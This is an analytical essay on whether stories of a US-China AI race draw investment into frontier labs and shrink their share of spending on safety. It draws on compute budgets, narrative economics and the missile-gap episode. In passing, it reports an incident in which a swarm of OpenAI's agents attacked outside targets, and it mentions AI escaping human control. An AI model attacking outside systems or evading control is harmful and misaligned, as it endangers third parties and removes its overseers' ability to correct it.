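# How stories of an AI race affect investment in AI labs and spending on safety

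## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

Politicians, executives and journalists often describe AI development as a race between nations, chiefly the United States and China, in which the country that arrives first gains a decisive advantage. One argument in AI policy is that this story attracts investment to AI companies, which raises the returns investors expect, and that the companies respond by putting a smaller share of their resources into safety. Safety spending here means the money, staff time and computing power used to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm, including through alignment research (getting models to do what their developers intend), testing and monitoring.

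No study seems to have tested this whole argument. Researchers have studied parts of it, often without AI in mind, so it matters which part each finding supports. To work that out, we need to know something about what AI companies buy and state the claim more exactly.

### What a frontier lab spends money on

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips and use only some of them for the lab. This difference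 matters for any argument about investors, because people who buy shares in Google are buying an advertising business as well as an AI lab, which isn't true of people who buy shares in Anthropic.

The largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Of that, $4.1 billion (42%) went to compute for research and development and $2.7 billion (28%) to compute for serving customers. Staff and everything else came to $2.9 billion. Revenue was $4.5 billion, so outside money had to cover roughly half of the spending.

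In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year earlier, its compute bill was about twice its revenue. But the company has also promised to spend far more than it now earns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that its commitments total at least $542 billion, with some running for as long as twenty years.

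### How a lab divides its compute

A lab can use a chip to serve customers, to do safety research, or to do capability research, which makes models more powerful. Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and the compute runs the tests. The long training run that produces a finished model uses less of this compute than outsiders tend to assume. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small part of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

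The split of compute spending between research and serving users changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. By 2025 the split was roughly even.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen want labs to publish such figures regularly, as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they drew up a finer list of categories. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with an invented lab:

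| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers (programs that check for misuse) | 4% |
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all of the "other" research is safety research, the lab's safety share is 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute. Including the safeguard classifiers raises it to 8% of all compute. The lab's use of compute is the same in each case, so a safety share means little unless its author says what total it is a share of.

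The line between safety and capability is also hard to draw. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it better behaved and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as something else, though they concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect measure. A lab that wanted to look responsible would presumably count ambiguous work as safety work.

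Compute is still the most promising thing to count. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute is a poor guide to total effort (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Fifty people reading transcripts and designing tests could do a great deal of safety work on very few chips.

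### The claim in four links

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, gives a version of the argument as it circulates in the business press. Mills describes a race "between labs, companies and countries", and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, face pressure to keep offering better models to justify those prices. In Mills's account the incentives for speed outweigh the push for safety. Spelled out in full, the claim has four links:

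1. **The story changes beliefs.** People who hear that nations are racing come to expect a larger prize from AI, or a larger loss from holding back.
2. **Beliefs move capital.** Because of those beliefs, investors, cloud companies and governments put more money into labs and their infrastructure than they otherwise would.
3. **Capital brings valuation pressure.** Having sold shares at a high price, a lab must show growth that justifies it, and this weighs on its decisions.
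4. **Pressure lowers the safety share.** Managers move staff and compute towards work that produces revenue or better models soon, and safety research gets a smaller part of the total.

All four links have to hold for the claim to be true. Even then, the race story could be a minor cause of the fall in the safety share, because the effect can get smaller at each link. Suppose the story accounts for a fifth of the money that labs raise, and the pressure that comes with all that money accounts for a quarter of the fall. If the effects simply multiply, the story is responsible for a twentieth of the fall.

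The story could also affect safety without influencing investors. A chief executive who believes a rival nation is about to win might rush the lab's work without any pressure from shareholders. A government that believes the same might decline to impose a limit on the speed of development or a minimum safety standard on every competitor. Safety would suffer in both cases, but investment would not be the cause, so a remedy aimed at investors would not address the problem.

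### What "crowding out" means

Critics who say the race crowds out safety may mean that a lab spends less on safety than it used to. They may mean that its safety spending has grown but has fallen as a share of its total spending. Or they may mean that it spends less on safety than it would have if the race story had never spread.

A fall in amount or share is measured between two dates, so an auditor with honest accounts could check it without any view about why it happened. Only the comparison with a world without the story is a causal claim, and from here on "crowding out" refers to that claim. It can apply to the amount or the share. It is also by far the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe that other world and it has to be estimated.

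Suppose a lab's research compute grows from 100 units to 1,000, while the part used for safety grows from 8 units to 40. Safety compute has risen fivefold, but its share of research compute has halved, from 8% to 4%. If the rest goes to capabilities, the lab used to put 11.5 units into capabilities for every unit it put into safety, and now it puts in 24. A spokesperson who says that safety spending is up 400% and a critic who says that the lab has cut safety's share in half would both be correct.

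Neither statement tells us what the race story did. For that we need a guess at where the lab would have ended up without it, and the same observed numbers are compatible with very different guesses:

| | Research compute | Safety compute | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| After, as observed | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| *Without the story:* customers would have paid for the same growth | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
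| *Without the story:* slower growth, steady share | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| *Without the story:* fairly fast growth, steady share | 700 | 56 | 8% |
| *Without the story:* slower growth, safety squeezed for lack of funds | 400 | 12 | 3% |

If customers would have paid for the same growth anyway, the story had no effect, even though the share halved. If the lab would have grown to 400 units without the story and kept its share steady, the story lowered the share but added 8 units of safety compute. If it would have reached 700 units at a steady share, the story halved the share and also reduced safety compute by 16 units. If the lab would have had less money without the story and cut safety more as a result, the story raised both the amount and the share.

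People will disagree about whether the case of 400 units at a steady share counts as harm. Someone who thinks safety research mostly needs a certain quantity of experiments will welcome the extra 8 units. Someone who thinks the need for safety work grows with the power of the models will conclude that things got worse, because the other 592 units went to capabilities. Accounting can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI risk works.

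To blame the race story for halving safety's share of compute, a critic would have to show that the story caused much of the growth from 100 units to 1,000, and that safety compute would have kept pace better without it. The share could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the story. Safety experiments may need fewer chips, as Anthropic suggested. The lab may have failed to hire safety researchers fast enough, and Tadepalli points out that without researchers there is nothing worth running on the compute. Or the lab may have changed how it categorizes projects.

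### Two races

The word "race" covers two contests, one between nations and one between companies, many of which are in the same country and compete for the same customers and staff. In a post that Mills quotes, President Trump gave "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" as a reason for the United States not to slow down. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), gave Anthropic "pole position" in the AI race, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which are also American companies.

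Commercial rivalry could produce everything that the claim attributes to the story of a national race with China. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes an economic model in which competing firms each put a smaller share of their resources into safety as more firms enter. The labs' own statements often concern commercial rivals too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company as telling prospective shareholders that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to do the work of building better AI, and that it would not slow down on its own. Anthropic has also written, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it would expect its figures, including how it divides its compute, to shift if there were coordination on the pace of frontier development. These sources give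 good reason to think that a lab's choices depend on what its competitors do, but not that they depend on a story about China.

The national and commercial races also have different remedies. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might do little for two San Francisco labs competing for the same corporate customers. A domestic rule binding every American lab would reduce that competition, but people who believe in the national race would object that it gives China the lead. The two races can also intensify each other, for example if a lab raises money by citing the race with China and then spends it on beating a domestic rival.

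### What evidence each link needs

To show that the race story changes beliefs, researchers would need to compare people who heard it with similar people who did not, ideally by choosing at random who hears it. They should study people who decide where the money goes, since a survey of the general public would reveal little about fund managers. They would also need to separate the effect of the story from the effect of real news. When a Chinese lab releases a strong model, investors hear the race story again and also learn something real about the competition.

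To show that belief in an AI race increases investment in labs, we would need evidence that funding rose with that belief after accounting for revenue and technical progress, which could attract the same money without a race story. Evidence about timing would help, as would investors' private memos, which are better evidence than the speeches they give after investing. The evidence also has to measure investment in labs specifically. Payments from customers are revenue, and spending on AI chips covers much more than labs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

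Useful evidence of valuation pressure would be a decision that a lab would have made differently at a lower share price, such as bringing a release forward or cancelling a project. Board papers and testimony from former staff could show this, as could a comparison of labs that depend on outside investors with labs inside a rich parent company. A lab's legal form may keep even high investor expectations from having much effect on its decisions. Anthropic, for example, explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

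Testing how pressure affects the safety share would require figures from several labs over several years, all using the same kind of total and the same definition of safety work. Researchers would then have to check whether the share fell further where the pressure was greater. The opposite is also possible, because extra money can pay for safety work that a poorer lab would have skipped.

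## Who says AI is a race between nations, and are they right?

How much investment can be attributed to the race story depends partly on whether the story is true. If the United States and China are racing for a decisive prize, investors who act on the story are mostly acting on facts they would probably have learned without it. If the race is partly an invention, the people who tell the story have helped create the pressure they describe. Some parts of the story are much better supported than others.

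### How the story spread

American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used those fears. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

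Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, thought that talk of an AI race reflected something real, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced its ambitions. But they considered the talk itself a risk, in addition to the risk of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

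Policymakers then took up the story. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT came out a month later, Washington saw the rise of a stronger version of the story, in which AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good.

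Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known account of this version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would "give a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He expected China to become a serious competitor once its leaders understood this. Critics of the race tend to skip his argument that a comfortable lead would make the world safer. He thought a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

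In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

### Who tells it now, and what they gain

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. The heads of several rival labs agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he said that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check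 AI development* (2026). A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress.

Officials also treat private labs' products as national victories. In The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026), Bessent calls an Anthropic model a breakthrough in the race with China only weeks after a court blocked the government's ban on using the company's technology.

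Companies draw very different conclusions from the same story, and each tends to favour a policy that would help its business. Most of the examples below come from Transformer's account.

| Who | What they say the race requires | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeping advanced chips away from China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Spreading American technology around the world | More chip sales abroad |
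| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Cheaper inputs and a large customer |
| Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, through campaigns they fund | Stopping state laws on AI | Fewer rules |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Faster adoption of AI by the military | Defence contracts |

Aschenbrenner gained from the story as an investor. Soon after calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

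These interests are a reason to check the story, but they don't show that it is false or that the people telling it disbelieve it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. That is a fair reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it has no bearing on how capable Chinese labs are. Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI guardrails, calls the race argument a "self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. Transformer's main funder also paid for some of the think-tank work that, by Transformer's own account, shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

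I would put more weight on the disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia. 

Both say that America must win, yet one wants to stop chip sales to China and the other wants to expand them. They can disagree about this because "winning" has no agreed meaning. For Sacks it meant that the world runs on American technology, while for Aschenbrenner it meant reaching superintelligence first. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, describes a similar difference between lab leaders in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). He says Amodei fears what an authoritarian state would do with advanced AI, whereas Altman and Zuckerberg see mainly an economic contest.

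Chinese commentators have noticed that the race story raises the status of AI companies. In Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the Shenzhen researcher Liu Shaoshan argues that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". An investor who believed that might expect the government to protect the company, and so pay more for its shares.

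### Are both countries running towards the same thing?

Chinese companies are competing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Chinese companies have much less money to do it with than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

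The evidence for a shared national goal is much weaker. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and that AGI is not their goal. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes Chinese developers as racing instead on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips in one large project, as a government rushing to reach AGI presumably would.

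Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, bases his critique on this mismatch. He calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and his co-authors argue that American technology companies and policymakers did most to promote the story, and that they projected their own ambition onto China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

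This critique is persuasive about official policy, but it is only partly reassuring. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme. China's choices also partly reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If chips became plentiful, the strategy might change. A country could also reach very powerful AI without making it a national goal, because its companies kept copying and improving on the leaders.

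### How large is the American lead?

Whether the US and China are in a close race depends on what you measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead of about nine to one in compute.

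Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Research speeds up by less than the compute does because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Both numbers are consistent with speed growing with the square root of compute. If that relationship holds, a lab that halved its research compute would still have 1.75 times as much as its rival and work about 1.3 times as fast. These rough estimates suggest that the United States could slow down considerably without falling behind.

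Compute also matters more if AI systems take over AI research, because the researchers would then run on chips, as well as their experiments. So people who expect AI to speed up its own development, as Aschenbrenner did, have a reason to think the American lead is larger than it looks from comparing today's models.

The lead could still disappear quickly. Parrack warns that China could erase much of it overnight by stealing a finished model, and that labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Both warnings support better security and export controls much more than they support cutting safety work, which is cheap by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race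 With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute.

### Would arriving first decide anything?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* recounts. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the steps by which people expect AI to provide one:

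1. AI systems learn to do AI research, so progress speeds up and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberweapons that disable retaliation, or missile defences that work.
3. The leader can then disarm its rivals, or threaten to, at little cost to itself.

The argument also assumes that the leader can keep control of its AI. If it can't, nobody wins.

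The first step looks more plausible than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. But faster progress gives the leader a permanent lead only if others can't copy it. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, much as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb.

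The later steps are more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Building drones and interceptors takes factories and time, and a rival with nuclear weapons might respond before they were ready. But even Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely. Nobody can test this before such systems exist, so it makes sense to plan for the possibility of a decisive advantage, but not to state confidently that the winner of an AI race would gain one.

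### Amodei's argument

Amodei's version of the race story is harder to dismiss than Trump's, because he agrees that going too fast is dangerous. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If American labs were six months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs worked at full speed, the lead would be gone. He thinks the world would then face AI from developers who take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and who could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided an accident.

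This also explains why Amodei wants both strict chip controls and a slowdown, which Chinese critics call a contradiction. A longer lead gives American labs more time to be careful. Amodei argued for a lead well before he called for a slowdown, including in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), which he co-wrote for The Wall Street Journal. His argument assumes only that Chinese labs would keep going if American labs slowed down, and that nobody could yet enforce an agreement to stop them. It doesn't require China to want superintelligence today. Some hawks think even Amodei concedes too much. Leavy (2026), for example, is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

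Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, and raises several objections:

- **A lead in what?** One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, or more AI in its factories. What matters is a specific capability that changes what one side can do to the other.
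- **Models are only part of national power.** Drones need minerals, components, factories and trained soldiers. A better benchmark score supplies none of these.
- **The AI might not obey.** Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he turns to China he imagines it as an obedient tool of the state.
- **A big lead could provoke an attack.** If Chinese leaders thought America was about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act against Taiwan or sabotage American labs before it was too late.

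The objection about national power is weaker if AI can do most research and engineering, since a lead in models would then spread to other fields, though factories would still take time to build. The objection about obedience isn't quite fair, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. His description of American companies as "carefully preventing" those risks is less convincing. He wrote the essay partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, and he says that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American labs are not much safer than Chinese ones, staying ahead improves safety less than he suggests.

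The half-speed example also assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace whatever American labs did. Hyams argues that Chinese labs advance largely through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that this is true, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and the lead would last longer than the simple arithmetic implies. How much American labs could slow down on Amodei's own terms depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which nobody seems to know.

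### Can the story make itself true?

Rendall and colleagues worry about a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's steps to protect itself as a threat. An American who believes that China is racing will support chip controls and faster development. Chinese officials see the controls, conclude that America wants to hold China back, and put more effort into AI. The American then has stronger evidence that China is racing.

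There are signs of the early stages. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Chan says linking export controls to safety has made China reluctant to discuss either. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails.

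This evidence shows damage to cooperation, but it doesn't show that American rhetoric made China spend more on AGI. Success by American labs would have encouraged Chinese investment anyway. The talk of a race also hasn't prevented diplomacy. In Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent says that the American lead is the reason Beijing wants to discuss guardrails.

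The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how much influence a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can have. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the missiles built in response, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap.

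The missile gap was in fact in America's favour. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead. Kennedy still asked Congress in March for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. In September, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The mistaken belief was only one cause, since the armed services had their own reasons to want the weapons and Kennedy wanted a force that could survive a first strike. But the belief had made a large build-up politically attractive, and the build-up continued after the belief was corrected.

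The Soviet Union then built missiles in large numbers, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this was a reaction to the American build-up.

The case supports the idea that a false story about a rival can raise government spending. It is weaker evidence about private investors, who lose their own money if they are wrong. A false belief about AI might also last longer than one about missiles. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count. Analysts can estimate how many chips a country has, but they can't infer from that what its best unreleased model can do.

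## How can a story change what investors and firms do?

Private companies have more reason than governments to check a story before acting on it, but economists have found evidence that stories affect how much these companies hire and invest. The best evidence is about the effect of general optimism on ordinary listed companies. It does not cover AI labs or stories of a race between nations.

### Stories as epidemics

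Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, urged economists to study popular stories as a cause of booms and recessions. By a narrative he means a simple story or explanation, true or false, that people like to repeat because it stirs emotions or seems to serve their interests. He argues that when people are unsure how to behave, they often think back to a story and take a role from it. A manager who doesn't know what AI will be worth in ten years might hear that there is an AI race and conclude that the firm should hurry.

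Mood can also affect how people judge financial risk. Shiller and two colleagues surveyed institutional investors and high-income Americans about the risk of a stock-market crash. Respondents gave a higher probability if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days. A local earthquake is hardly evidence about share prices, so fear is the more likely explanation.

To describe how stories spread, Shiller borrows a model of disease from 1927. It divides a population of N people into three groups. S people have not yet picked up the story, I people are spreading it, and R people have lost interest. The number of spreaders changes at this rate:

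dI/dt = cSI − rI

The first term is the number of new spreaders in each period. S times I is the number of possible meetings between someone who is spreading the story and someone who hasn't picked it up, and c is the rate at which the story passes between any one such pair. The second term is the number of people who stop spreading it, where r is the share of spreaders who lose interest in each period.

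Factoring out I gives dI/dt = I(cS − r), so the number of spreaders grows as long as S is greater than r/c. When a story is new, almost everyone is in the first group, so the number of spreaders grows if cN/r is greater than 1, meaning that the average early spreader passes the story to more than one person before losing interest.

Shiller's example starts with 100 people, one of whom is spreading the story, with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. In the first period, 0.005 × 99 × 1 = 0.495 people start spreading the story and 0.05 stop, for a net gain of 0.445. The threshold r/c is 10, so the number of spreaders rises until only 10 people haven't picked up the story. By then, about 67 people are spreading it. After that, spreaders lose interest faster than they find new listeners, and the story dies out even though nobody has refuted it.

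Less contagious stories behave very differently. Keeping everything else the same and solving the model for lower values of c gives these results:

| Contagion rate c | cN/r | People who ever pick up the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 0.0006 | 1.2 | 35 |
| 0.0007 | 1.4 | 53 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 10.0 | nearly 100 |

Near the threshold, telling a story slightly better can greatly increase its reach. One of Shiller's examples is the Laffer curve, which the economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew on a restaurant napkin in 1974 to argue that tax cuts could raise revenue. The idea that high taxes discourage work was at least as old as Adam Smith, but it became famous after 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published a colourful account of the dinner, which Laffer couldn't remember. Wanniski offered no data showing that American taxes were too high.

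The race story has some of the features that Shiller associates with popular stories. It sets "us" against "them", and the people who tell it stand to gain from it and can adjust it until it catches on. But nobody seems to have estimated its contagion rate c or its recovery rate r. It has also come back several times since 2017, which the basic model doesn't allow. A variant in which people can pick up a story again after losing interest would fit better, though new events in China could explain the revivals just as well.

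People may also keep acting on a story after they stop repeating it. A lab that signs a twenty-year contract for computing power when excitement is at its height still has to pay after the excitement ends. Counting how often newspapers mention a race would miss this continued effect.

*Epidemiological Expectations* (Carroll and Wang, 2022) describes how economists have used similar models for many kinds of expectations. The models can show how a story might spread, but not that it changes what people do with their money. Shiller conceded that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that stories cause economic fluctuations. He also accepted that economists can't easily rule out the reverse, that changes in the economy cause the stories.

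### Measuring optimism in company reports

Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, tried to measure the effect of stories on companies. They collected about 101,000 annual reports filed by publicly traded American companies between 1995 and 2018, and transcripts of calls in which managers discuss results with investors. They took 230 positive words, such as "achieve" and "opportunities", and 1,354 negative ones, such as "loss" and "decline", from a dictionary made for financial documents. A company counted as optimistic in a given year if its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample.

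Optimistic companies increased their staff by 3.6 percentage points more in a year than pessimistic ones, and their physical capital by 3.7 points more. When Flynn and Sastry allowed for each company's productivity and previous size, the differences fell to 3.1 and 2.7 points. Optimism in one year's report also predicted hiring the following year.

These estimates use firm fixed effects, which means they compare each company only with its own average over the years. Suppose one company always writes cheerful reports and always grows by 10% a year, while another always writes gloomy reports and never grows. A comparison between the two would link cheerfulness to growth, even if the writing had no influence on anything. Comparing each company with itself avoids this problem because it removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as a talented founder, a habit of boasting or a position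 in a growing market. It doesn't remove the effect of things that change, such as a new product.

Flynn and Sastry also compared companies with others in the same industry and year, so that a boom across a whole industry would not be mistaken for an effect of optimism.

### Is the story only good news?

The main objection is that managers write cheerfully because they already know business is good. A manager who has just won a large contract will probably write an upbeat report and hire more people. The report would then predict the hiring, but the contract would have caused both.

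Flynn and Sastry tested this by checking whether optimistic companies did better afterwards, as they should have if their optimism reflected good news. Over the next three years, optimistic companies' productivity grew no faster than that of pessimistic ones, and their profitability and share returns were worse. Companies tended to become more optimistic after their productivity, profits or share prices had risen, but the optimism didn't predict further success.

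The result for share returns is weak evidence on its own, because if investors already knew the good news, the share price would have risen before the report came out and later returns would be ordinary. Profitability might also fall for a while, because a company pays for an expansion before earning from it. The result for productivity is stronger evidence, because real improvements should raise later productivity whether or not investors knew about them.

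Flynn and Sastry also found that managers at optimistic companies were 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points more likely to forecast higher sales than their companies achieved. This suggests that managers believed what they wrote. But only a small part of the sample published sales forecasts, and the lower estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

Another test used changes of chief executive due to death, illness, personal issues or voluntary retirement. Such a change can alter a company's outlook without any news about its business. Optimism predicted about as much extra hiring in these cases as in the full sample. However, a new chief executive may change the company's strategy as well as its tone.

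Together, these tests make it unlikely that optimism in an average company's report only reflects good news. They are less convincing for a bet on a new technology, which might take longer than three years to pay off. A company that built early for a product that took five years to sell would look overoptimistic in these tests even if it was right.

Even when a story is openly fictional, its effect on investors is hard to isolate. American shares fell sharply on 23 February 2026, and Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) attributes part of the fall to a scenario by the firm Citrini Research. The scenario, written as a memo from the future, describes an economy in which AI has replaced so much office work that households stop spending. IBM's shares fell about 13% that day, but we can't attribute their fall to the memo without ruling out other news about the company.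 Investors might also have been persuaded by a good argument in the memo that they hadn't considered, which would make their reaction more reasonable than panic.

### How optimism passes between companies

Flynn and Sastry found that optimism spreads between companies. When the share of optimistic companies in an industry was 10 percentage points higher, each company in it was about 2.8 points more likely to be optimistic the next year. They found a similar figure for the whole economy. Both figures held up when Flynn and Sastry accounted for economic growth in the years before and after. That adjustment should have weakened the figures if companies were all only reacting to the same conditions.

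The industry figure is more reliable than the economy-wide one. Flynn and Sastry had only about two dozen years of data, which include few swings in mood across the whole economy. When they calculated the margin of error in a way that allows for shocks that affect every company in the same year, they could no longer distinguish the economy-wide figure from zero.

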